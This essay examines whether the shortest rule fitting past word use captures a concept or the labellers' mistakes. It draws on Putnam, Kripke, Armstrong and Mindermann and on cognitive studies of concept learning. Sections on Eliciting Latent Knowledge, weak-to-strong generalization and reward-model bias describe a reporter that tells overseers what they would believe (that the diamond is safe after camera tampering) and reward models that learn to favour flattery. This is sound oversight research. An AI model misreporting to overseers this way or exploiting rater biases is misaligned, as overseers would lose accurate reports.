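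Suppose somebody in 1750 wrote down how everything people called "water" looked, tasted and behaved. Their double would have written the same record. Any method that works out an extension from the record alone must then give the same result on both planets. This includes choosing the shortest rule, whatever the language or reference machine, so no measure of simplicity can give Putnam's answer from such a record. In the vocabulary of 1750, the shortest rule might be "clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid", which includes both liquids.

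Some fool's gold may already be in the record of what people have called "gold". Kripke imagines people introducing the word for the substance that "almost all" of a sample consists of, so that they can later throw out a few pieces of iron pyrites. A two-part code excludes such pieces less reliably. Suppose people have called 100 pieces "gold", and the language has a single symbol for the element with atomic number 79. The element rule then takes 3 bits, while "shiny yellow mineral" takes five symbols, or 15 bits. Each exception adds 8 bits, and ending the list of exceptions adds 1 bit. If one piece is pyrites, the total is 3 + 8 + 1 = 12 bits with the element rule and 15 + 1 = 16 bits with the rule about looks, so the shorter code excludes that piece. If two pieces are pyrites, the total with the element rule rises to 20 bits, so the shorter code uses the rule about looks and counts both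 pieces as gold, while Kripke's account excludes both.

Putnam describes a piece of metal that Archimedes couldn't have distinguished from gold, but which might have separated into two metals when melted. Putnam thinks that after watching some experiments, Archimedes would have concluded that it might not be gold. A richer record would include how all the pieces behave when people melt, weigh and cut them. An account of that behavior is likely to be shorter if it sorts the pieces by element, because the element predicts so much else. Simplicity could therefore lead people to group the pieces by substance rather than appearance, but they would still need a reason to think that the word refers to that substance.

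### Recording causes instead of looks

A record of past use can include more than how things looked. The observer in the warehouse made a similar choice about what to record by leaving the metal inside each object out of the table. We could instead list the samples that caused people to say "water", with all their properties. Every sample on Earth's list would then be H₂O and every sample on Twin Earth's would be XYZ, so the shortest rule could differ between the planets.

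But "clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid" still fits Earth's list as well as "H₂O" does, and which is shorter depends on the language. In Lewis's canonical language, H₂O has a fairly short definition, while defining "tasteless" and "drinkable" requires describing human bodies. Choosing the simplest description in that language would therefore give Putnam's answer about Earth.

Including the causes of past use shrinks the disagreement between the shortest rule and Putnam's account, but doesn't remove it. The two might still disagree about Twin Earth. If the formula for XYZ takes more bits than a description of how the liquid looks and tastes, the shortest rule for the Twin Earth word "water" also covers H₂O. Putnam's account excludes H₂O however long the formula is, because speakers meant the same liquid as their samples.

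### A sample of what?

A speaker who points at a glass filled from Lake Michigan and says "this is water" is pointing at something that is H₂O, a liquid, a drink and found in lakes. To know which kind of thing "water" refers to, we need to know whether the speaker named the sample as H₂O, as a liquid or as something else. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as".

Description length alone can't identify the right kind if the speaker has given only positive examples. "Everything" fits any list of them and takes only 3 bits in the observer's language, so the shortest description would count all things as water. We can penalize wide kinds by requiring the description to also identify each sample among the members of the kind. If one in a thousand samples of liquid is H₂O, identifying each sample takes about ten more bits under "liquid" than under "H₂O", so "H₂O" has the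 shorter total after a few samples. But if every sample came from Lake Michigan, the same penalty would eventually favor "water from Lake Michigan".

Naturalness excludes that rule, since Lake Michigan has no short definition in physics. Naturalness is less useful when several candidates are natural. H₂O includes ice and steam, which people often don't call water. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, is another hard case. Raatikainen reports that Kripke later discussed it and found a "degree of looseness" between everyday and scientific usage. Putnam had already said that which properties are important depends on people's interests. He thought that whether silicon-based animals on Mars that look like tigers would be tigers depends on the context.

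In their textbook *Language and Reality*, Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny combine causes with descriptions. On their account, the person who introduces a word has to think of the sample under some general category, such as a substance or an animal. The category determines what sort of kind the word stands for, and the sample determines which kind of that sort. If the person who introduces "water" thinks of the sample as a substance, the word refers to H₂O rather than to drinks or things found in lakes.

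Kripke discusses a similar suggestion by Peter Geach and notes that the speaker may choose the wrong category. The biblical Lot might have named his guests believing they were men, and the names would still have referred to them even though they were angels. A speaker can avoid this mistake by choosing a broader category, but that leaves more candidates for the referent. The hybrid account must also explain how the speaker's idea of a substance came to refer to substances. If it appeals to another sample and another category, the same question arises about that category. The hybrid account doesn't remove the need for simplicity or naturalness, which could help fix reference where the chain of explanations ends.

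Jade is a good test because its samples don't share one underlying structure. As Putnam explains, people apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions but much the same texture. If a word always referred to the most natural kind among its samples, one of the minerals would not be jade. People instead say that there are two kinds of jade. Putnam thinks they would say the same about water if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth.

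He adds that if the samples had too many different structures, their superficial features would decide what the word applied to. Description length gives a reason for this. "Jadeite or nephrite" takes three symbols, and each further mineral adds two, while a rule about texture stays the same length. With enough minerals, the texture rule is shorter, and it also covers undiscovered minerals.

### Does the sceptic's argument apply to causes?

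Kripke published the sceptic's argument about plus and quus two years after the book edition of *Naming and Necessity*. Miller argues in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference* that the two books conflict, because the sceptic's argument also undermines causal accounts of reference.

Colin McGinn hoped to use causal history against the sceptic. Suppose the sceptic claims that "tiger" means "tigvark", where a tigvark is a tiger before some future date or an aardvark from then on. McGinn's reply is that people's use of the word traces back to tigers, not aardvarks. But Miller points out that the animals at the start of this causal chain were also tigvarks by the sceptic's definition.

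Penelope Maddy looked for the answer in the brain of the person who introduces the word. In her account, gold of any shape produces a certain pattern of nerve activity, and yellow flowers don't, so the person is responding to the metal rather than to its shape or color. But pyrites can produce the pattern too, and pieces of gold that are very small or far away don't. Maddy therefore let the world determine which things are the same kind as the sample. Miller replies that the world could determine which things belong to each kind without determining which kind "gold" refers to.

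Simplicity could help here, since the definition of "tigvark" has to mention a date and a second animal. Miller mentions Lewis's natural properties as a possible repair for both McGinn and Maddy, though he thinks it would take a lot of work. A causal theory repaired in this way is no longer an alternative to naturalness, because it uses history to supply the samples and naturalness to select the kind. The objections to ranking kinds by how natural they are therefore apply to it too.

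Miller goes further and treats the causal picture as a form of the dispositional theory that Kripke's sceptic rejects. He thinks that to exclude tigvarks, defenders of the causal picture would have to say that "tiger" correctly applies to whatever a speaker is disposed to call a tiger. But a similar clause for "gold" would make the word correctly apply to pyrites for anyone who mistakes pyrites for gold, and Kripke denied that it does. Defenders of the picture therefore have good reason to reject the clause and rely on naturalness instead.

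The two books might also be compatible if they answer different questions. In ethics, someone can hold that moral judgments express attitudes rather than state facts, and still be a utilitarian about which actions are right. Miller considers whether someone could similarly use causal history as the standard for assigning referents while holding that no fact makes an assignment true. He concludes that they can't, because the view in ethics explains moral truth through better and worse methods of forming attitudes, and a method needs rules that people can follow correctly or incorrectly. A theory of meaning can't assume such rules, since the sceptic has questioned them.

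Raatikainen, who leaves the sceptic's argument aside, stresses that Kripke offered a picture of reference and repeatedly denied that it was a theory. The picture presupposes that speakers can intend to keep a word's reference the same. It can therefore explain how reference passes from one speaker to another, but it does not answer someone who doubts that the first speaker referred to anything.

### When the reference changes

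Sider's *Kripke's theory of reference* summarizes the causal theory of names as the claim that a use of a name refers to an object if a chain of properly linked uses leads back to an initial baptism of that object. Gareth Evans's counterexample is "Madagascar", which, according to Evans, was a native name for part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island. Because Polo intended to keep the reference the same, the chain seems to lead back to the mainland, yet the name now plainly refers to the island.

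Kripke replied that people use names to communicate with other speakers of their language, and that their present intention to refer to the island overrides the distant link. He left a precise statement of this for later work, so the picture doesn't specify when, or after how many uses, a mistake becomes the new correct use.

A two-part code handles the present meaning of "Madagascar" well. The island fits nearly all recorded uses, and listing the few early ones about the mainland as exceptions adds little to the code's length. But this would count the original speakers as mistaken about their own word. It is more accurate to say that the name referred to part of the mainland in their language and to the island after Marco Polo's mistake had spread. That account has the same form as the definition of "grue", with a date and two outcomes, and here it is correct. Anyone who prefers short rules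 would have to allow for such changes, which requires evidence about what speakers at different times were trying to talk about, as well as a list of the things they applied the name to.

### Names, kinds and other words

The causal picture suits words for things people can encounter but can't fully describe, such as names of people and places and words for substances and species. It also suits the names of some diseases. Putnam notes that cases of tuberculosis turned out to have a common cause, while typical cases of some other diseases share only a cluster of symptoms. Speakers may therefore need medical research to find out whether a disease's name refers to an underlying kind.

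The picture doesn't fit "bachelor" or "hunter". Being a bachelor doesn't depend on any hidden feature, and "hunter", as Putnam points out, simply means one who hunts.

He thought words for artifacts mostly work like "gold". If everything people call a pencil turned out to be an organism, he would say pencils are organisms, but he allowed that someone might say there are no pencils. This doesn't help much with the first beanbag chair. It has little in common with a wooden chair except what people use it for, so "the same nature as these samples" can include it only if the relevant nature is a purpose. The qua problem then returns, because someone has to choose that purpose over the materials and the shape.

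"Death" is harder to classify. One could say that it always referred to the underlying condition of the bodies people called dead, and that doctors later discovered this condition. But the heart and brain definitions both fit those bodies, so what people cared about when they called someone dead may be a better guide.

The causal picture helps least with "plus". Philosophers generally hold that numbers don't cause anything, so nobody can have introduced the word through causal contact with addition. Miller suggests that a dispositional theorist would instead explain mathematical words by their role in reasoning, but the sceptic could raise the quus problem again for that explanation.

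## Does the simplest fit capture the concept or the labelers' mistakes?

People have called some pieces of pyrite "gold", and any long record of a word's use contains mistakes like this. Kripke used such mistakes in one of his main objections to dispositional theories of meaning. If "+" stands for whichever function matches the answers a speaker is disposed to give, then any wrong answers she is disposed to give count as correct.

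Preferring short rules lets us treat scattered mistakes as exceptions, but mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to separate from the concept, like those of the speaker who forgot to carry digits when drunk. A labeling practice is the rule that predicts what people will say about a case, including their mistakes. If those mistakes are frequent and regular enough, the shortest rule that fits past use is the labeling practice rather than the concept.

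### How many mistakes it takes

Suppose the warehouse workers mean "red" by "dax" and have labeled 1,000 objects. The observer now works from camera images and writes definitions in a programming language in which defining red takes 100 bits. During the night shift, a red lamp makes white objects look red, so the workers call them daxes. A clause that predicts these mistakes takes another 60 bits.

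The observer can state the concept and list the wrong labels. If k labels are wrong, the list takes log₂ C(1000, k) bits, where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 1,000. Stating k takes another ten bits. The observer can instead add the clause about white objects at night and use the ten bits to say that no exceptions remain.

| Wrong labels | Concept and list | Concept and error rule |
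|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 + 43 + 10 = 153 bits | 100 + 60 + 10 = 170 bits |
| 50 | 100 + 282 + 10 = 392 bits | 100 + 60 + 10 = 170 bits |

If the workers make five mistakes, the shortest description lists them separately from the rule for "dax". If they make 50, it includes the error rule instead, which also predicts that the workers will call the next white object they see at night a dax. The switch happens at eight mistakes because listing seven takes 57 bits, which is shorter than the error rule, and listing eight takes 64, which is longer.

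The simplest fit captures the labelers' mistakes only if the mistakes follow a rule. If workers made 50 mistakes by pressing the wrong button at random, almost certainly no description of those mistakes would be much shorter than 282 bits, so the shortest description would still list them individually. If the lamp caused 40 of them and the other 10 were random, the shortest description would include the error rule and list the other 10, for a total of 248 bits.

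Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the problem worse. Suppose the lamp causes five mistakes in every 1,000 labels. After 2,000 labels, listing the ten mistakes takes 88 bits, so the 60-bit error rule is now shorter. At any fixed rate of mistakes, the list keeps growing while the error rule stays the same length. The observer could exclude the error rule by rejecting anything longer than 100 bits, but would have to know in advance how long the concept is.

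### Which part is the concept?

If the shortest program contains the error rule, the rule may be hard to identify and remove afterwards, because a correct concept can have the same form. The program classifies anything red, or anything white at night, as a dax. "Jadeite or nephrite" is also an either-or rule, and nobody thinks that people who call nephrite jade are making a mistake. A concept can also depend on the time of day. Music that is too loud at three in the morning may be fine at three in the afternoon.

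The program could keep the two parts separate, with one rule for the concept and another for the cases in which the workers get it wrong. But there are several ways to divide the same labels:

- "Dax" means red, and the workers are wrong about white objects at night.
- "Dax" means red, or white at night, and the workers are never wrong.
- "Dax" means not red, and the workers are wrong about everything except white objects at night.

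All three predict the same labels and are about the same length. The last is absurd, but it is only two uses of "not" longer than the first. If the workers had meant "not red", reversing both the concept and the mistakes would have added no length, because it would remove one "not" and add another.

We recognize many mistakes because people correct them. A worker who sees the white object by daylight will probably say that it was never a dax. The observer can record the correction, but then has two labels for one object and needs a reason to trust the later one. People sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, for instance because a confident colleague disagrees. Daylight is a better guide to color than a red lamp, but to use this as a reason, the observer has to know that "dax" is about color and how lamps affect the way colors look.

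### Goals and the way people pursue them

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result about goals. They model a person as moving through a series of states and choosing an action in each. Her policy π specifies the action she takes in every state. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner p represents all her rationality, biases and bad habits, and turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behavior if p(R) = π.

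Even if an observer knows a person's whole policy, her behavior is compatible with every reward function, because some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy whatever the reward. If the observer acts for her without assuming anything about how rational she is, the outcome is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some possible reward function.

Preferring simplicity, the usual remedy for results of this kind, doesn't work here because three compatible pairs are simple to construct from the policy itself. The last column of the table gives what I think are their counterparts for "dax".

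| Pair | How she chooses | What she wants | Counterpart for "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | follows π whatever her goals are | nothing | the word has no meaning, and the workers use it out of habit |
| (p_g, R_π) | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | to do exactly what π prescribes | a dax is whatever the workers call a dax |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | to avoid what π prescribes | a dax is whatever they don't call a dax, and they are always wrong |

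Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The argument that they are short starts from the shortest pair compatible with π. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function yields π, and a few simple instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If these steps add at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

The fourth pair, (−p, −R), reverses both the true goals and the true way of pursuing them. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing a pair adds at most c bits to its length, and reversing it again gives back the original, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c. An observer who picked the reversed pair and tried to help her would work against everything she wanted.

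All of this assumes a "reasonable" language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if constructing the three degenerate pairs, or reversing both signs, adds at most c bits to any pair. A language is reasonable if c seems low enough. They concede that in some languages the true pair has the program "0" and everything else is very long, since program length depends on the reference machine. But the constructions and sign reversals are short in ordinary programming languages. For example, finding the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison.

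They prove that, given a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are among the shortest, and the true pair and its reverse have similar lengths. They argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable account of someone's goals, and they think that definition would already solve most of the problem.

They offer three kinds of evidence for this conjecture. First, human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences. Second, judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person over time, so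 someone who divides behavior into goals and biases has to make choices that the behavior doesn't determine. Third, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for making the division.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. The planner that always outputs π takes about as long to run as π itself. For the other two degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the extra time is small if the planner can read the program for the reward function. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three standard pairs, but one could get around it by combining them, for instance by using one pair in half of all states and another in the rest.

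### Is the argument too strong?

Critics have mainly attacked the conjecture. A true account of someone's goals and biases is complicated, but so is her behavior. If her brain pursues certain goals with certain biases, a program that does the same might be the shortest one for π. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to construct them would be to run the true pair first. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove.

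The true pair contains information that the behavior leaves open, but it doesn't have to be longer as a result. For example, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe determine what would have happened in other circumstances, which a record of actual events doesn't include. They might still be the shortest description of those events.

The comparison with physics also suggests that the argument may prove too much. The history of the universe could be described by an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens, or by an initial state that contains the entire history and a law that does nothing. If degenerate pairs like these refute a preference for simplicity about goals, they would seem to refute it in physics as well, where most people trust it.

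One answer is that the division matters more for goals. Any compatible pair predicts a person's actions equally well, but someone who wants to help her needs the right reward function. The same is true of concepts. Every way of dividing the workers' labels into concept and mistakes predicts what the workers will say about a white object at night, but the divisions differ on whether the workers will be right. There may also be real laws of nature that a short description can capture, while a brain might not contain separate parts for goals and planning.

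These objections also do not address the reversed pair. Even if the true pair is the shortest of all, its reverse is at most c bits longer, and in another reasonable language it could be a few bits shorter. Simplicity does seem to guide people once they have set such pairs aside. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives it in public, and picks charities that achieve nothing. We could credit him with sincere concern and a long list of biases, or conclude that he wants to look generous. Many people would reasonably choose the second, shorter explanation, but both explanations assume he is fairly good at getting what he wants.

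That shared premise is a normative assumption. People often agree about who is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions. They suggest finding a small set of them and working out the rest from data.

One suggestion is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he will win. She makes the same choice in both cases, even though her goals are opposite. If we could see that she called because her estimate of her chance of winning, based on the cards, was above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we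 would have to know that the relevant state of her brain stands for the cards, so the method depends on already knowing what that state refers to.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem for an AI system that knows more than the people who label its examples. In the paper's example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the vault's machinery carries out some plan. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

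At least two reporters fit those cases. The direct translator puts the predictor's inferences about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator has learned the labeling practice, so it answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that no person could tell, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's is that it is still there.

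A mistake in the labels favors the human simulator, which reproduces it, while the direct translator's correct answer counts as an error. By the earlier calculation, if the direct translator is 60 bits shorter and there are 1,000 labels, it has the shorter total with up to seven mistakes and the longer total with eight. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, which leaves only the lengths of the two reporters to compare.

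A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator only if the predictor represents the world in terms close enough to ours. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The length of that specification depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it represents the room as a collection of atoms, the direct translator has to define "diamond" in terms of atoms. The more levels there are between the predictor's vocabulary and ours, the longer the direct translator becomes, while the human simulator's model of people stays the same length, so at some point the human simulator is shorter. Williams's difficulty with defining shoes in the language of particles is similar.

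Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and describe what they see as moving objects. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a complexity penalty could therefore select the human simulator.

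Penalizing computation is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. No conclusive objection to this was found, but neither was a guarantee that it works. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, it remains so with this addition.

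Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about mistakes in the labels. They suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, using a second AI system to point out how the labelers might have erred, and rechecking any label that has an unusually large effect on the reporter. They also note that a reporter able to learn from 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. These measures should catch many mistakes that someone can recognize, but they are less useful against mistakes that every labeler makes confidently, even after hearing the objections.

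### What students learn from weak supervisors

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a capable model copies the mistakes of a weaker supervisor. They trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and checked whether the strong models outperformed their supervisors, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. The stronger model was trained to match the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, but it was still more accurate than the supervisor.

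*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy could train on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. (If correct labels would have brought the student to 80%, it has recovered half the gap between 70% and 80%.) The paper tests whether the gain comes from what the student already knows and the teacher doesn't. It pairs four teachers of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the original study. Li and Cai (2026), summarizing this work in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, report that the gains depend on how well student and teacher complement each other as well as on accuracy.

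Pretraining may have given the student a short description of the intended concept but not of the supervisor's mistakes. Similarly, the theoretical paper *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a result that weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model can't fit the weak model's mistakes. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes simple models and finds that a student can outperform an under-regularized teacher if it is more strongly regularized, which limits how closely it fits every detail. The student can also outperform the teacher if its regularization suits the target better, or if it learns easy features from the teacher and already has the hard ones from pretraining.

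Such protection can wear off during training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training a strong model for too long on weak labels, because the model will start to fit their errors.

Li and Cai describe exactly which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits, for squared error and students that are linear in the labels. In the simplest case, the student can represent functions along only some directions, and it inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that lies along them. In one of their examples, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is higher when the supervisor's largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent. So a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how much of its error a student will inherit.

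They also prove that unlabeled data can't always show whether the student will do better than its supervisor. In their construction, each of two supervisors gives the same answers in two possible worlds, but the correct function in one world is the negative of the correct function in the other. A student trained on the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. Without some trustworthy labels, any method of predicting which will happen is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, however much unlabeled data it has. This resembles the reversed pair of goals and planner, although the proof is different.

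In Li and Cai's theory, a modest number of clean labels can settle the question, because they are needed only to measure the few quantities that the supervisors leave undetermined. "Clean" here means right on average, with only random noise. Someone therefore has to know which labels have no systematic error, and Armstrong and Mindermann would class that knowledge as a normative assumption.

The results so far are less reassuring about human supervisors. Li and Cai's theorems cover linear students, not language models. If something similar holds more widely, a student avoids copying its supervisor's mistakes to the extent that it can't represent them. A language model trained on much of what people have written may be able to represent human mistakes very well. GPT-2's mistakes may have been harder for a stronger model to reproduce than a tired person's would be.

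### Reward models and their raters

Reward models are a more direct test of whether AI systems learn people's biases. They learn to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then use them to train language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models used as judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose answers 60.1% of the time. It reports miscalibration rates above 50% for vague answers and answers full of jargon. It also reports that the data used to train popular reward models had imbalances between chosen and rejected answers that could have taught the models to rely on such features.

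Reward models appear to pick up patterns in their raters' choices, but not every pattern is a mistake. Readers may prefer a structured answer because it is easier to use. They are less likely to want jargon once they think about it. Still, we can call a preference for jargon a bias only if we have some idea of what the raters were supposed to judge.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains how a bias could get into the reward. Its argument concerns raters whose condition shifts their judgments in a consistent direction, and it uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

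P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, so that careful raters would choose each half the time. If tired raters choose the more flattering one 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices gives it a reward 0.41 higher. Training a language model on this reward then encourages flattery.

Suppose instead that raters make random mistakes, pressing the wrong button in one comparison out of ten. Two equally good answers still get equal rewards. An answer that people prefer 80% of the time now wins 74% of comparisons, so its advantage in reward falls from 1.39 to 1.05 but stays positive. This matches the calculation for the daxes, where only mistakes with a pattern became part of the rule.

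A model that has learned a systematic mistake may still contain the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one, especially in the middle layers.

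In these models, the concept and the error rule seem to be at least partly separate, as in the program with one rule for each. But Mallen and colleagues introduced the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were mistakes. If the labels came from real people, a researcher who found two such patterns in a network would still need another reason to say which is the concept.

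## Do people extend concepts by the simplest rule?

Knowing what kinds of rule people tend to have in mind would help an observer separate a concept from the mistakes people make in applying it. Psychologists study this by inventing categories, showing people examples, and recording how they classify objects. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* suggests that people may settle on the simplest category consistent with the examples they have seen. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments on which categories are hard to learn, and less from experiments on how people classify new objects.

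### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study that used eight objects differing in shape, color and size. There are 70 ways to put four of the eight in one category and four in the other. Many of these have the same structure and differ only in the role of each feature, as with "squares against triangles" and "black against white". Ignoring such differences leaves six types.

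The original study had only six participants, so *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated part of it with 120 students. A computer showed one object at a time, the student chose a category, and the computer gave the right answer. Each student continued until they had classified 32 objects in a row correctly or completed 400 trials.

| Type | An example of the category | Average trials to learn it |
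|---|---|---|
| I | squares | 44 |
| II | black squares and white triangles | 85 |
| III | large squares, and small black objects of either shape | 122 |
| IV | objects that have at least two of the features square, black and large | 127 |
| V | every square except the small white one, plus the small white triangle | 134 |
| VI | objects that have exactly one, or all three, of the features square, black and large | over 190 |

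The order of difficulty matches the one Shepard and his colleagues found. Type I is the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, which don't differ reliably from one another, and then Type VI.

People learn Type II faster than Types III to V, which is surprising. In Types III to V, a single feature such as "square" sorts six of the eight objects correctly, while in Type II no single feature does better than chance. Several theories based on how similar the objects look therefore predicted that Type II would be harder. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn it faster because they can ignore size altogether. That is a preference for rules that use few features, which isn't quite the same as a preference for short rules.

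### Feldman's formula lengths

Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), proposed that the length of a category's shortest formula explains the whole order of difficulty. He measured length by counting how many times the formula mentions a feature, and allowed formulas to use only "and", "or" and "not". "Black squares and white triangles" mentions a feature four times. Listing the four members of one of these categories in full would take twelve mentions, three for each object. Feldman compressed the six types to lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty.

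He then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller group. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Each of the 215 participants saw all the members and non-members of a "species" on one screen for ten to twenty seconds, then classified the same amoebas one by one. People made more mistakes when the formula was longer, and fewer when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together these two factors explained about half the variance in performance.

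Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter versions of some of Feldman's formulas, using a procedure based partly on a standard method that the philosopher Quine helped devise. Type III needs only four mentions, as its description in the table shows, so it ties with Type II. Type IV needs only five: "square and either black or large, or else black and large". People learn Type II much faster than Type III, so formula length no longer exactly matches the order of difficulty. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that nine of the 41 formulas were longer than necessary, and that correcting them weakens the overall predictions.

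Vigo instead proposes a measure based on symmetry, which is how much of a category survives when one feature of its members changes. A square stays in the Type I category if its color or size changes, but changing any one feature of a Type VI member removes it from the category. Vigo reports that this measure, combined with the category's size, predicts the order of difficulty of the six types and does well on Feldman's 41. So even if some kind of simplicity makes categories easier to learn, it may not be the shortness of the rule.

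These results also don't directly show how people extend concepts, because Feldman's participants had seen every amoeba with its label before the test and never had to classify a new one. The experiment shows which categories people can learn and remember, but people reveal a preference for one extension over another only when they classify objects that nobody has labeled for them. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, also asked how far Feldman's result would generalize beyond categories defined by yes/no features.

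### A grammar as a prior

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) presents a model that makes predictions about new objects. The model starts with a grammar that generates a rule by randomly choosing how many alternative definitions the rule has, then how many conditions each definition has, and finally which feature each condition mentions. A rule's prior probability is the probability that the grammar generates it. Longer rules need more choices, so they are generally less probable.

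The model multiplies this prior by e^(−b) for every example the rule gets wrong, where b measures how reluctant the learner is to dismiss an example as an outlier. This is again a two-part code, in which each exception adds b / ln 2 bits. Showing the same examples N times is equivalent to multiplying b by N, so the model predicts that people will start with a simple rule that has exceptions and move to a longer, more accurate rule as they see the examples again. Goodman and colleagues report this shift in an experiment where two features each predicted the category fairly well and a relationship between two other features predicted it perfectly. People relied on the single features at first and on the relationship later.

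They also applied the model to a category that seems unfriendly to rules. Four yes/no features describe each object, and the examples are:

- Category A: 0001, 0101, 0100, 0010, 1000
- Category B: 0011, 1001, 1110, 1111

Members of A mostly have zeros, but there is no feature they all share. Philosophers and psychologists call this a family resemblance, after Wittgenstein. Eleanor Rosch and others showed in the 1970s that people treat some members of everyday categories as better examples than others, which seems to conflict with the idea that people use definitions. In this experiment, people put 0000 in category A 82% of the time, although they had never seen it in training. They put 1100 there only 53% of the time.

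The model reproduces this pattern closely (R² = 0.98) by assuming that different people hold different rules. One person might think A means "the first feature is 0", and another that it means "the third feature is 0". Each rule sorts seven of the nine examples correctly. Both include 0000, but only the second includes 1100, so the average across people looks graded even if each person follows a definite rule.

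If people choose rules this way, agreement about past use can hide disagreement about new cases. With odds of 64 to one favoring the red rule over the smooth-cube rule, most of the warehouse workers would adopt it, but in a large workforce some would adopt the smooth-cube rule, and nobody would notice until the red egg arrived.

The good fit doesn't show that people use rules. An older model, which compares each new object with remembered examples, reached an R² of 0.96 on the same data, although it has more adjustable parameters. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four models to their learning curves for the six types, and the best one also compared new objects with stored examples, while learning which features to attend to. If people learn this way, they classify the red egg by how much it resembles the objects they remember, without using a rule.

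### When the shorter rule loses

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, studied generalization with a number game. A computer program uses a concept that covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and shows participants a few random examples. Participants then judge how likely other numbers are to fit the concept. After seeing only 16, they spread their guesses widely. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people think the concept is powers of two.

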